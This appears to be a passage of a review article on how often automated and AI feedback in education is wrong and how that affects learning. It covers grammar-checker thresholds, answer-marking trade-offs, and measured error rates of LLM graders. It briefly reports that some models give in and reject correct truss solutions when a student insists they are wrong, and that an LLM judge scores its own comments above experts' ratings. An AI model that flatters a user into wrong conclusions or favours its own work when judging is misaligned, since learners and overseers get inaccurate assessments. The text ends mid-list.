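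The group with accurate feedback and the group whose feedback was always wrong both improved significantly, and both gained significantly more than the group with no feedback. The group whose feedback was always wrong also reported more confusion and spent longer on the problems than the group with none. The abstract reports no significant gain for the group whose feedback was wrong half of the time.

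Steinbach and colleagues suggest that learners noticed the errors, spent longer on the feedback and so thought harder about the mathematics. This fits with learners rating the feedback as less accurate the more errors it contained. If this is right, wrong feedback can make people think harder, at least if they can tell that it is wrong.

Hirst describes a 1991 experiment by DeGrandpre and Buskist in which people received instructions about which of two keys to press to earn points. When the instructions were always false, people learned to go against them. When they were true half of the time, people followed them erratically. Likewise, a learner can work out how to treat consistently wrong feedback if she can check it against something. People in the experiment could check the instructions against their points, and a mathematics learner can check some answers by substituting them back into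 the equation.

However, the parallel may not explain the result. A worked solution with one false line still shows a learner the method, which an inverted "Correct" or "Incorrect" does not. Both results can also be true because the studies made different comparisons. Steinbach and colleagues compared feedback containing errors with no feedback, so their result shows that a flawed explanation can be better than none, while Li and colleagues compared a wrong mark with an accurate one.

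The group with half-wrong feedback showed no significant gain, but this is weak evidence that mixed feedback is worse than constantly wrong feedback. With about 63 people in each group, a modest real gain could easily go undetected. Still, mixed feedback is the closest to what real software gives, and its results are the least reassuring. The test also came straight after the practice and repeated the same questions, so a learner could succeed by remembering them. Steinbach and colleagues want later studies to examine long-term effects and separate the types of error.

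*From Intuition to Understanding* (2025) examines students who discussed physics misconceptions with an "AI peer", a chatbot in the role of a fellow student. Students' improvement between tests didn't appear to depend on whether experts judged their conversations correct. The paper calls this initial evidence. The errors weren't planted, so the incorrect conversations may have differed from the correct ones in other ways, such as the difficulty of the concept. Still, the chatbot's role may matter, because students who expect a classmate to be wrong sometimes may question claims they would have accepted from a tutor.

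If expecting mistakes helps learners, a warning might be enough. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, tested this with 252 twelve- and thirteen-year-olds at a school in Tokyo. A cartoon fox gave the pupils hints as they solved pairs of equations. Some were told that the fox could make mistakes and that they should think critically about its guidance, while the others were told only to read its messages carefully. The hints were always right.

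Surprisingly, pupils who were warned that Maddox might make mistakes asked it for more hints than the others did, 1.09 per step against 0.75. They may have wanted a second hint to check the first, or the warning may have made them less sure of themselves. They made about as many errors as the others and took about as long. The researchers couldn't say whether the warned pupils learned more, because cancelled classes kept many pupils from taking the post-test. Since Maddox made no mistakes, the experiment also can't show whether a warning helps pupils catch one.

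### Whether knowing more protects a learner

The chat tutor experiments mostly support the view that beginners are the most vulnerable to wrong feedback. Stevens Institute of Technology reports that errors hurt performance on the practice problems more among participants with less prior knowledge of statistics. Errors also hurt women's performance more, for reasons the researchers don't establish. In the mathematics experiment, Steinbach and colleagues found that learners with more prior knowledge were better at recognising inaccurate feedback, but prior knowledge made no significant difference to how much the errors affected their learning.

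Results from the programming course suggest the opposite. Li and colleagues compared students in the course who expected an A with those who expected a B or C. In the survey, the stronger students noticed 18% of false acceptances and the weaker ones 28%. A false acceptance also reduced the stronger students' predicted chance of a correct post-test answer by more, from 45% to 19%, compared with 24% to 11% for the weaker students.

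The second difference is smaller than it looks, because both groups lost a little over half of their chance of success. The weaker students lost fewer percentage points partly because their chance was lower to begin with. Li and colleagues suspect that the difference in noticing arose because stronger students were more confident in their wrong answers and so more ready to believe feedback that marked them correct.

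The studies may seem to conflict because they define knowledge differently. Software can falsely accept an answer only when the student has got the question wrong, so even an A student knows too little to answer it. Her good grades have only made her used to being right. By contrast, a student who asks a chat tutor about a topic she has partly learned, such as statistics, has some knowledge that a false claim can contradict. If this explanation is right, general ability protects a learner much less than knowledge of the particular point on which the software is wrong, but no experiment has yet separated the two.

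Teachers sometimes show pupils a worked solution that contains a mistake and ask them to find and correct it. Booth and colleagues (2013), cited by Nagashima and colleagues, found that this can deepen understanding more than studying correct solutions alone. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) adds that in mathematics classes such examples tend to help pupils with high prior knowledge more than those with low. For teaching people how a robot behaves, it advises perhaps showing faulty examples only to those already familiar with such machines, and good examples to novices.

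The pupils in those lessons know that the solution contains a mistake, and their task is to find it. Software that makes a mistake by accident doesn't tell learners to look for one, so those lessons don't show that such mistakes are good for advanced learners.

Being able to use a correction matters as much as noticing the mistake. Among students in the programming study who recognised that they were wrong after a false acceptance, strong students were more likely to succeed later than weak ones. One interviewee gave only wrong answers in both the practice and the post-test, and accepted the program's verdicts by default because they knew too little Python to judge them. Even when the student knew an answer was wrong, the samples were little help: "I guess I understand it a little bit, but not really." The student compared reading them to sitting through a lecture, and wanted a tutor to talk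 it through with. More accurate verdicts would have helped this student little without a better explanation.

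## Whether passing wrong work or faulting correct work does more harm

An instructor or developer can usually make marking software stricter or more lenient. A stricter setting lets less wrong work through but faults more correct work, and a more lenient one does the reverse. Whoever sets up the software therefore trades one mistake against the other, even if not deliberately.

### Setting the threshold

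Most marking programs calculate a score before they give a verdict. The program in the Illinois programming course, for example, used the words in an explanation to estimate how likely it was to be right. If such a program passes every answer it rates at least 50% likely to be right, it passes a right answer rated 55% and also a wrong answer rated 60%. If the instructor raises the threshold to 70%, the program fails both, so she has exchanged a false acceptance for a false rejection. No threshold marks both answers correctly, so only a better program could do so.

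Reducing one kind of error rarely increases the other by the same amount. *Identifying Quality Indicators in Student Self-Reflections in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a system that checks whether students' written reflections cover certain points and prompts them to discuss any they left out. On a cautious setting, it correctly found 6,330 gaps but would have prompted students 264 times to discuss something they had already covered. A setting that matched human experts more closely correctly found 6,876 gaps but would have given 440 of these confusing prompts.

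The share of confusing prompts was only 4% on the cautious setting and 6% on the other, but the choice between the settings depends on the extra prompts that the less cautious one gave. Of those 722 prompts, 176 (24%) were confusing. The extra prompts are worth having only if a confusing prompt does less than about three times as much harm as a useful one does good.

Language models have no obvious threshold when they correct grammar, because they produce a corrected text instead of a score. In *Precision–Recall Trade-off on the Inference Level for LLMs in Grammatical Error Correction*, Staruch and Graliński (2026) used the repetition penalty as a substitute. This setting makes a model more or less likely to reuse words that have already appeared. Most of a corrected sentence is copied from the original, so a value below 1, which encourages reuse, makes the model change less, and a value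 above 1 makes it change more. The table gives results for Gemma2-9B, a small Google model that they had trained further on corrected English sentences. The last column is calculated from precision and recall.

| Repetition penalty | Precision | Recall | Wrong corrections per 100 errors in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 77% | 67% | 20 |
| 1.00 (no effect) | 75% | 73% | 25 |
| 1.05 | 67% | 75% | 37 |
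| 1.10 | 55% | 74% | 61 |

Raising the setting from 0.95 to 1.00 adds about six right corrections and five wrong ones for every 100 errors. Raising it to 1.05 adds another two right ones and twelve wrong ones, and at 1.10 recall starts to fall too. Some of the "wrong" corrections are harmless rewrites that the human annotators hadn't made. Staruch and Graliński recommend values below 1 for language-learning tools and values above 1 for proofreading by native speakers, but they did not test the settings on learners.

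### An experiment with cautious and eager flagging

Nagata and Nakatani tested on learners whether passing wrong work or faulting correct work does more harm. Other researchers had already argued that grammar checkers should favour precision but, according to Nagata and Nakatani, had given no concrete reason.

The two researchers hypothesized that imperfect detection would teach better than perfect detection, because a learner who sees all her errors marked may just copy the results, while a learner with an imperfect checker has to look for errors herself. They also expected cautious flagging to teach better than eager flagging, because a learner can use a few reliable flags to search her essay for similar errors, whereas with many unreliable flags she spends her time judging them.

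Twenty-six Japanese college students each wrote up to ten essays, usually two a week, on topics such as "My hobby" and "Gardening". In each session they planned for five minutes, wrote for 35, and waited five minutes for the feedback, which showed errors in red. They then had 15 minutes to rewrite the essay with a dictionary and a one-page guide to articles and plurals. The researchers told them that the feedback might flag correct text and miss errors.

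The software looked only for errors in articles and in singular and plural nouns, which are hard for Japanese speakers. It predicted from the surrounding words whether a noun was countable and flagged, for example, a plural noun that it predicted to be uncountable. It flagged nothing if the prediction's probability was below a threshold, which was 0.60 in the eager version and 0.90 in the cautious version. A third group got corrections from a native speaker, who stood in for perfect detection, and a fourth got no feedback.

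The researchers measured each student's error rate, roughly the number of these errors per noun phrase in the first draft. They fitted a curve to each student's rates, assuming that the rate falls by a constant proportion with every session. The students started at an average of 32%. The table's last column shows the rate that the curves imply after ten sessions.

| Feedback | Students analysed | Precision | Recall | Sessions needed to halve the error rate | Error rate after ten sessions |
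|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native speaker | 4 | – | – | 16 | 21% |
| Cautious software | 6 | 72% | 25% | 18 | 22% |
| None | 5 | – | – | 29 | 25% |
| Eager software | 7 | 60% | 31% | 47 | 28% |

Feedback from software with a high threshold for flagging errors worked nearly as well as the native speaker's, although the software missed three-quarters of the errors. Feedback from software with a low threshold was worse than none. The results therefore favour a high threshold. They don't support the idea that imperfect detection teaches better than perfect detection, though Nagata and Nakatani note that an even higher threshold might have worked better than the native speaker's feedback.

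For every 100 errors, the cautious version flagged 25 of them and about 10 correct phrases. The eager version flagged 31 errors and about 21 correct phrases, so about 11 of its 17 extra flags were false. Nagata and Nakatani suspect that the false flags confused the students, and perhaps discouraged them by making the software seem even less accurate than it was.

However, each group had only four to seven students, and the paper reports no significance test, so one or two unusual students could have changed the order. Nobody wrote more than ten essays, so the figures of 16 to 47 sessions come from extending the curves well beyond the data. After ten sessions, the eager group and the group without feedback were only about three percentage points apart. The researchers also left out four students who had finished fewer than eight essays, two of whom were in the native speaker's group of six.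 If those two were the least motivated, the native speaker's result looks better than it should. Nagata (2010) warns in a project report on the same experiment, *Evaluation of error detection systems to maximize the learning effect*, that the conclusion may not hold generally, since the experiment was small and covered few kinds of error.

Nagata's students may also have searched for unmarked errors partly because they had 15 minutes set aside for rewriting and a grammar guide on exactly the errors in question, which few learners have at home. Nagata expected that learners would find a missed error by analogy with the flagged ones more easily than they would recognise a false flag. But Lavolette and colleagues suspected that students who used Criterion looked only at what it underlined.

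The software's detection also became less accurate over the ten sessions because the students made fewer errors. If a student halves her errors while the eager version goes on faulting the same number of correct phrases, its precision falls from 60% to about 43%, even though the software has not changed. A threshold that suits a beginner can therefore be too eager for the same learner a year later.

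### Why grammar-correction contests favour precision

Researchers who build grammar correctors compete on shared test essays. In 2014, Ng, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *The CoNLL-2014 Shared Task on Grammatical Error Correction*, ranked programs from 13 teams on 50 essays by students in Singapore. They scored the programs with the F-measure, which combines precision (P) and recall (R) in one number:

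F = (1 + β²) × P × R ÷ (β² × P + R)

The measure with β = 1, called F1, weights precision and recall equally. The 2013 contest used F1, but in 2014 the organisers changed β to 0.5, which gives precision more weight than recall.

One of their examples contains the words "There is no a doubt, tracking system has brought many benefits". The sentence needs three corrections: deleting the "a", making "system" plural, and changing "has" to "have". A program that only deletes the "a" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3. Its F1 is 0.5 and its F0.5 is 0.71. A program that makes all three corrections and six unnecessary ones has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is also 0.5, but its F0.5 is only 0.38.

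Using F0.5 instead of F1 would also have reversed the ranking of Nagata and Nakatani's two settings. The eager setting, whose users learned less, scores higher on F1 (0.41 against 0.37), while the cautious setting scores slightly higher on F0.5 (0.52 against 0.51).

Ng and colleagues justified the change by arguing that people will adopt a checker only if its corrections are highly accurate, and that a missed error is not as bad as a wrong correction. This argument is about user acceptance and doesn't show that learners learn more. Staruch and Graliński nevertheless cite the contest for the idea that learners should get fewer, more precise corrections so that software doesn't misteach them. *Neural Grammatical Error Correction for Romanian* (2026) also holds that systems should suggest a correction only when they are quite sure. Nagata and Nakatani's small experiment is much more direct evidence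 about learning than either of these statements.

The preference for precision also depends on who reads the flags. Wang and Yuan (2024), in *Assessing the Efficacy of Grammar Error Correction*, argue that students need high precision because false flags mislead them, whereas teachers need high recall to save time finding errors. They tested a corrector on sentences by science and engineering students in Japan. In 300 of the sentences, it found 242 grammar errors, missed 321 and made five unnecessary or debatable corrections, for a precision of 98% and a recall of 43%. Wang and Yuan conclude that the corrector is ready for students to use. But teachers had chosen the sentences because they contained errors, so the corrector had few chances to fault a correct sentence, and its precision would probably be lower on whole essays.

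Teaching assistants also preferred a system that flagged too much. In *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, they edited an AI's suggestions before students saw them, and several said it was easier to dismiss a false flag than to find a problem the AI had missed. Someone who knows the subject can dismiss a false flag quickly, but the students using Criterion tried to change more than half of the correct passages it flagged.

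### Why marking answers may call for the opposite

For software that marks whole answers, Li and colleagues recommend reducing false acceptances first, at least when the aim is for students to master the material. They found that false rejections mostly led students in the programming course to reword explanations they understood, while false acceptances left misunderstandings in place. They also think false rejections are easier to remedy, because a student who fails already wants to know why. Students tolerate false rejections better in low-stakes work than in exams.

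The course's instructors had chosen to err on the side of passing work before they had any evidence of the effects of false acceptances. Complaints will tend to push other instructors the same way, since few students report undeserved points.

Li and colleagues' advice seems to contradict the rule for grammar checkers, but the mistakes differ. When a grammar checker misses an error, it leaves the sentence unmarked, and the learner may still find the error. When an answer-marking program passes a wrong answer, it marks the answer as right, which made students in the programming course less likely to admit their mistake. False rejections differ too. A student whose correct answer is rejected can compare it with sample answers, while a language learner whose correct article is flagged often has nothing to compare it with.

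A rough calculation with the programming-course figures can show how much the choice between a lenient and a strict system depends on the students. It is only an illustration, because the two systems are invented and the estimates come from one small study. Suppose students submit 100 answers, 40 of them wrong. System A, the lenient one, passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 2% of right ones. System B, the strict one, passes 2% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones.

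In the survey, a false acceptance lowered the chance of a correct post-test answer by 20.9 percentage points, and a false rejection lowered it by 30.7. In the interviews, a false acceptance lowered it by 11.5 points. The drop from a false rejection was not statistically significant in the interviews, so the calculation uses zero.

| | System A (lenient) | System B (strict) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers passed | 4 | 0.8 |
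| Right answers failed | 1.2 | 6 |
| Later answers lost, survey figures | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Later answers lost, interview figures | 0.46 | 0.09 |

The lenient system does less harm according to the survey figures, but the strict one does less according to the interview figures. Li and colleagues suspect that explaining their answers protected the interviewees from the effects of false rejections. If so, strict marking suits students who stop to reflect on feedback, and lenient marking suits those who click through it.

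The interview result is less clear-cut than it appears in the table. The estimated loss from false rejection was 5.4 points. With that figure instead of zero, system B loses 0.42 answers and system A loses 0.52, which is close to a tie. System A does less harm in this example if a false rejection is more than two-thirds as harmful as a false acceptance.

The share of wrong answers also matters. If 60 of the 100 answers were wrong, as they might be on a hard exercise, then based on the survey figures the two systems would each lose about 1.5 later answers. An instructor might want stricter marking on hard exercises than on easy ones, because hard exercises produce more wrong answers that could be passed and fewer right ones that could be rejected.

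The calculation also counts every lost answer equally, although a student who leaves out the name of an input has lost less than one who still misreads the code. If a loss from false acceptance counts double, the survey figures give 2.0 for system A and 2.2 for system B, so the lenient system has little advantage even on those figures.

### Pronunciation software

Developers of pronunciation software face the same choice. These programs typically compare each of a learner's sounds with a statistical model of how native speakers pronounce it, and flag the sound if the match falls below a threshold. Developers have often preferred to let some mispronounced sounds pass, because a learner who is repeatedly corrected on sounds she said properly may get discouraged or replace a good pronunciation with a worse one. The argument for strictness is that an uncorrected mispronunciation can become a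 habit, and the learner often can't hear the difference herself.

A learner's level affects this choice too. Suppose a program catches 80% of mispronounced sounds and wrongly flags 5% of correct ones. If a beginner mispronounces 40 sounds in 100, the program flags 32 of those and 3 correct ones, so about 9% of its flags are false. If an advanced learner mispronounces 10 in 100, it flags 8 of those and 4.5 correct ones, so 36% of its flags are false.

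### Making either mistake less harmful

Designers can also reduce the harm from both mistakes, so that the threshold matters less. One way is to show model answers, so that learners can check the verdict against them. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, an AI tutor accepted a student's explanation that some code copied a list without its non-string items, when the code actually left out the strings. The student noticed the mistake after the tutor showed sample answers.

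Students in the programming course had sample answers too, but often skimmed or skipped them after a pass. Li and colleagues considered warning students that the program sometimes passes wrong answers, or giving extra credit to those who find such cases. They doubt that everyone would respond, and they don't want students to spend time rereading feedback on material they already know. Under system A, about 63 of the 100 answers pass and only four of those are wrong, so students would have to recheck about 16 passes to find one mistake. Li and colleagues would rather prompt selected students, such as those who seem more confident than their answers justify. For false rejections, they suggest a forum where students can discuss the verdicts, like the discussion pages the language-learning app Duolingo had for machine-marked translations.

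Software can also withhold uncertain corrections. In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) had a language model correct each sentence eight times and kept only the corrections that recurred in enough versions, choosing the required number separately for each set of texts. The reasoning is that unnecessary changes vary more between attempts, because there are few ways to fix a missing article but many ways to rephrase a sentence that was already fine.

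The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on learners' essays and on web pages that contained few errors.

| Text | Method | Precision | Recall | Unnecessary changes per 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners' essays | One attempt | 52% | 62% | 56 |
| Learners' essays | At least 6 of 8 attempts agree | 67% | 52% | 25 |
| Web pages | One attempt | 20% | 62% | 249 |
| Web pages | All 8 attempts agree | 38% | 33% | 54 |

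On the learners' essays, voting removed about three unnecessary changes for every good correction it lost. It did not help a model that researchers had trained to avoid unnecessary changes. It also takes eight times as much computing, and it can't remove a mistake that the model makes every time, like GPT-4's repeated misreading of one variable in the Munich exam.

The same votes could give learners a separate confidence figure for each correction, which PyrEval's confidence column did not do. A correction that appeared in all eight attempts deserves more trust than one that appeared in six, though someone would first have to check how often corrections with each vote count are right.

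Leaving an error unmarked can also do harm, because the learner may take the sentence to be correct. A checker could reduce this risk by highlighting doubtful passages without proposing a change, so that the learner knows to look them up. Software that marks whole answers can't leave them unmarked, because students expect a result, but it can send doubtful answers to a teacher, as Texas does with its state tests. For practice work, this is feasible only if the teacher has time to read all the doubtful answers.

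## How often current systems give wrong feedback

Published error rates for feedback from language models range from 0.14% to 50%. The studies differ in their models, tasks and definitions of a mistake. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) describes more than 5,000 mathematics tutoring dialogues with five small open models. In that study, the choice of success criterion affected the results more than any change the researchers made to the models.

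### The Munich practice exam

One of the most careful counts comes from the Munich practice exam, in which 70 students received 2,389 comments from GPT-4, which had the lecturer's solution to every question. The researcher who grades the real exam read all the comments, and a colleague checked the ones flagged as faulty. They found at least one error in each of 167 comments (6.99%), or about 2.4 faulty comments per student. They counted anything that might mislead or confuse a first-semester student as an error, so some of the errors are minor.

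GPT-4 made a mistake in 137 of about 1,238 comments on wrong answers (11%) and in 30 of about 1,151 comments on right ones (2.6%). At those rates, a student who gets 30 of 34 questions right would receive about 1.2 faulty comments. A student who gets only 10 right, and so needs the explanations more, would receive about 2.9.

Herklotz and colleagues distinguish between mistakes that students can easily notice and those they probably can't. Among the easily noticed mistakes, GPT-4 brought birds and fish into a question about owning cats and dogs, and sometimes used English words in German comments. These mistakes mainly distract or frustrate students. The researchers also count the rejected 0.3021 euro as easy to notice, though they accept that it could mislead an insecure student. They worry more about fluent but wrong explanations, which "silently" introduce false ideas. For example, eight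 comments confused ordinal variables with nominal ones, whose categories have no order.

The researchers didn't count the mistakes of each kind or test whether students noticed them. In a survey at the end of the course, 93% of respondents rated the feedback useful. They may have missed most of the mistakes, or found the feedback useful despite them.

### What has changed since GPT-4

The Munich exam took place in January 2024, so its error rate describes an older system, and some earlier models did much worse. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* summarises several of their error rates. Half of the 30 GPT-3.5 explanations of beginners' logical errors contained at least one incorrect statement. When GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 looked for timing errors in programs that do several things at once, their precision never exceeded 44%, so most of the errors they reported did not exist. *The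 Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* reports that GPT-4 marked explanations of code with 86% accuracy, no better than a much simpler program that looked at the words in the answer.

In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 marked the handwritten computer graphics exam in Saudi Arabia. AlGhamdi, who teaches the course, judged 400 of the model's comments and rated 95% accurate, 3.2% partly accurate and 1.8% inaccurate. The table combines his figures for right and wrong answers.

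| Type of question | Comments | Accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 100 | 97% |
| Short written answer | 80 | 95% |
| Analysis | 120 | 99% |
| Evaluating an argument | 80 | 100% |
| Drawing | 20 | 40% |

Six of the seven inaccurate comments were about the one drawing question. On the other questions, 8 of 380 comments (2.1%) were less than fully accurate. On the drawings, the notes students had written on the page sometimes influenced Claude's comments more than the drawing did.

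Claude seems to have made fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did in Munich, although it had to read handwriting in Arabic and English. The comparison is loose because the exams covered different subjects and AlGhamdi judged the comments alone, by his own standard. Rerunning the Munich exam with a newer model would be a better test.

The lowest error rate comes from *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial by Google and the mathematics platform Eedi. LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, drafted 3,617 chat messages to pupils aged 13 to 15, and human tutors approved or changed each one before it was sent. Five drafts (0.14%) contained factual errors. Christodoulou scaled the same rate up to a million errors a year.

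Several features of the trial kept this rate low. LearnLM's prompt included the pupil's wrong answer, the correct solution and an explanation of the likely misconception. It mostly asked short questions, which contain few claims that could be false. The tutors also looked for errors only among the 926 drafts they had changed, so the count excludes any errors in drafts they approved unchanged. About a third of the changes (roughly 311, or 8.6% of all drafts) were meant to make a message clearer or fit the conversation better. Counting confusing messages as wrong feedback, as the Munich researchers did, could give a much higher rate for the same drafts.

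The form of the feedback matters too. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026) covers 6,693 submissions from 215 students. Some students received hints in ordinary language, 92.5% of which were helpful. Others received test cases, which pair an input with the output a correct program should produce, and only 66% of these were valid. An invalid test case can make a correct program look broken, which amounts to a false rejection.

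### Solving, judging and explaining

To help a student expand 3(x + 4), a tutor must at least find 3x + 12 herself, recognise that the student's 3x + 4 is wrong, and work out that the student multiplied only the first term. A model that solves problems well may still be poor at judging or explaining a student's work.

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) accepts that judging a proof right or wrong is usually easier than finding one. But it warns against using a model's scores to measure progress on an unfinished proof, because the model may be unable to solve the problem. Giving feedback to a student who is stuck halfway through a problem requires judging progress in the same way.

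Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) report in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* that GPT-5 solved 97.4% of a set of school word problems. When shown flawed solutions to problems from the same set, it identified the first wrong step in only 4.8% of those solutions.

Much of this gap may come from the way the researchers numbered the steps. In one flawed solution, GPT-4 quoted the same false statement that human annotators had marked, but placed it in step 3 instead of step 2. The annotators numbered steps from 0, so a model that numbers them from 1 would fail on every flawed solution, even if it understood all the mistakes. In another case GPT-4 missed the first error and pointed to a later one, so some of the gap is probably real.

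*TrussTutor-Bench* (Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 newer models on 200 engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of straight bars that hold up bridges and roofs. Each model first solved the problems, then judged solutions that the researchers had generated to resemble student work, some correct and some with one planted error.

Together, the 13 models marked flawed solutions correct in 30 of 2,795 cases, about 1%. In another 50 cases, they detected an error but identified the wrong step.

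Some of the models had more trouble with correct work. The researchers sent each model a correct solution with a message in which the student insisted it was wrong, said that her friends, the professor and the textbook all had a different result, and asked where the mistake was. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Problems solved | Correct solutions confirmed despite the student's doubts |
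|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 95.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.0% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.5% | 90.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.5% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.0% | 70.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 74.0% | 46.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra solved almost the same share of the problems, but GPT-5.6 Sol rejected about six times as many correct solutions. Even on problems it had solved itself, GLM-5.3-Flash rejected half of the correct solutions, while Gemini 4 Argon rejected 1.6%. The best models now judge solutions nearly as well as they solve problems on this task, but a cheaper or slightly older model may still mark a student's correct work as wrong.

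Several features of the test limit what it shows about ordinary homework. The solutions were typed, with numbered steps that followed the standard method, and the planted error was nearly always in step 1 or 2. The researchers didn't ask about correct work in a neutral way, so the rejections may reflect a general tendency to find fault as well as a tendency to agree with the student. They also didn't grade the explanations. Most models defended correct solutions less often when the researchers had written the problem than when it came from a textbook, and for GPT-5.6 Sol the difference was 19 percentage points. If this holds generally, models are more likely to reject correct work on exercises that a student's own teacher wrote.

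Real students also reach right answers by unusual routes. In *MUSE*, Cen and Sonkar (2026) simulated conversations about 150 programming problems, each with three valid solutions. If the tutor had suggested a method, the simulated student always proposed a different one. When the student's reasoning was correct, the four open models acting as tutors went along with her method, or gave advice that suited any method, in only 34% to 59% of conversations. In the rest, they steered her towards another method. In one example, the tutor acknowledged that the student's method was valid but moved her on to a faster one.

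Steering a student away from a valid method isn't quite a false rejection, because the tutor may never call the method wrong, but the student may still conclude that it was. The four models were also much weaker than the strongest available, and one of them, GPT-OSS 120B, judged all the replies, including its own. Extra training on examples of better tutoring raised the rate for another, Gemma 4 12B, from 51% to 61%. Neither this experiment nor the truss problems tested whether the newest models accept correct but unusual solutions.

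A student can also choose the right answer for a wrong reason. *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) tested whether models could detect this. Of the students in the test set who answered correctly, 61 had a hidden misconception and 2,221 did not. The table gives numbers of students, calculated from the published percentages. BERT is an older and much smaller language model, which the researchers trained for this task.

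| Model | Misconceptions detected (of 61) | Students wrongly said to have one (of 2,221) | Share of detections that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 35 | about 16 | 69% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43 | about 198 | 18% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51 | about 400 | 11% |

Gemini 3 Flash wrongly detected misconceptions in only 8.9% of the students who understood the material, but there were so many of these students that more than four-fifths of its detections were false. Software could do less harm by asking the students it flags to explain their reasoning further than by telling them they have a misconception. The researchers gave the two larger models the option of asking for clarification.

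Current systems notice mistakes more reliably than they explain them. *Knowledge Distillation for Automated AI Tutor Evaluation* (2026) compares how DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ChatGPT 5.5 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied to students' mistakes. Depending on the model, 91.5% to 100% of replies recognised that there was a mistake, 72.5% to 78% showed where it was, and 46.5% to 63.5% made clear what the student should do next. A vague reply isn't necessarily bad, since a tutor may want students to find the error themselves.

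Another program judged these replies, which is a weakness because language models can be biased judges of feedback. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, OpenAI's o1 scored its own comments higher than human experts did, and scored teaching assistants' comments lower than the experts did.

*Beyond Score Accuracy* (2026) compares comments from language models with comments from university instructors. The instructors pointed out a conceptual error in 15% of their comments, and the models in 5% to 7%. The models mostly listed what an answer had or hadn't mentioned. On the weakest answers, 47% to 57% of the models' comments included praise, compared with 23% of the instructors'. Every sentence in such a comment might be true, so counting false statements would miss the problem. But a student who has misunderstood a concept, and reads only that she left out a term, isn't told about the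 error she most needs help with.

### How often people give wrong feedback

Human markers disagree about grades, but researchers have seldom counted the mistakes in teachers' comments the way Herklotz and colleagues counted GPT-4's. Most comparisons score the overall quality of the feedback, so they don't give a human error rate to compare with the 7% found in the Munich study.

In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, each of the 27 students had one session with a "human" tutor and one with an "AI" tutor, but the same person wrote the replies in both, so any mistakes in the "AI" sessions were human mistakes.

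In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, nine teaching assistants and o1 commented on 90 students' explanations of code. Three researchers scored the comments out of 10 without knowing who had written them. They looked at whether a comment recognised what was right, identified a problem, gave useful guidance, avoided giving away the answer and sounded natural. o1 averaged 8.5, and the assistants' averages ranged from 6.0 to 9.6, with only two higher than o1's. Scores of 8 or more were generally acceptable, and 79% of o1's comments reached that level, compared with 62% of the assistants'.

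The assistants had no deadline, so they may have written better comments than they would in a busy week. They still sometimes overlooked the main mistake. One student described a piece of code line by line when the question asked for its overall purpose. An assistant replied that the answer was "super close" and questioned only the word "input".

*Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (Abdulsalam and Aroyehun, 2025) compared how an expert tutor, a novice tutor and seven language models, including GPT-4, replied to the same mathematical mistakes. Human raters judged whether each reply identified the mistake, located it, offered guidance and told the student what to do next. The novice's replies were clearly worse than the expert's. The larger models came close to the expert, and the weakest model did about as badly as the novice.

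These comparisons suggest that a good model can already match the teaching assistant or novice tutor many students would otherwise have. They don't show that the model is wrong less often, because a pleasant, relevant comment can score highly overall and still contain a false claim.

### What an average hides

In the Munich exam, GPT-4's error rate was 7%, but the risk of a wrong comment depended mostly on the question. GPT-4 made no mistakes on 13 of the 38 questions and wrote more than 30 faulty comments on each of two others. One of these two asked students to read the quartiles (the values that cut off the lowest and highest quarters of the data) from a new table. In 34 comments, GPT-4 used an earlier table, so about half of the class received wrong information.

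Four repeated mistakes account for 88 of the 167 faulty comments: the wrong table, the misread variable about children, the mismatched chi-squared explanation and the rejected 0.3021 euro. Students often check their understanding by comparing notes, but two students who received the same false explanation would take each other's agreement as confirmation.

An average error rate can also hide a high risk for students who work in unusual ways. Suppose that 95 students in a class of 100 use the method they were taught, and the software gives 2% of them wrong feedback. The other five use another valid method, and the software gives 40% of them wrong feedback. The average error rate is only 3.9%, but about half of the mistakes affect those five students. A developer who tested the software mainly on typical answers would hardly notice this problem.

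Repeated errors are easier for a teacher to find and fix than rare ones. If half of the comments on a question contain the same error, a lecturer who reads five of them has about a 97% chance of seeing it. She can then correct it for the whole class by rewording the question or the model solution. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs in 1% of comments, she would have to read about 300.

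## Whether feedback for practice can be kept apart from grading

In the Illinois computing course that Hsu and colleagues studied, one program marked both homework and exam questions. An instructor who uses one program for both can't easily demand strict accuracy on the exam while accepting less on the homework. People who hold a third view think the accuracy a result needs depends on what people do with it, whether they can undo a mistake, and whether anyone would notice one, rather than on whether the assessment is called formative or summative.

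### Justifying each use of a result

Michael Kane, an American measurement theorist, has developed the point about use most fully. Since the early 1990s he has argued that validation applies to a particular interpretation and use of a test's results, not to the test in general. He says that whoever proposes a use should spell out the steps of reasoning from the student's answer to the decision, then look hardest for evidence on the most doubtful step.

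Suppose a student expands 3(x + 4) as 3x + 4 in a quiz, the software marks it wrong, and her school wants to move her to a slower class. In Kane's terms, the argument for moving her has four steps.

1. Scoring: her answer is wrong, so the software was right to reject it.
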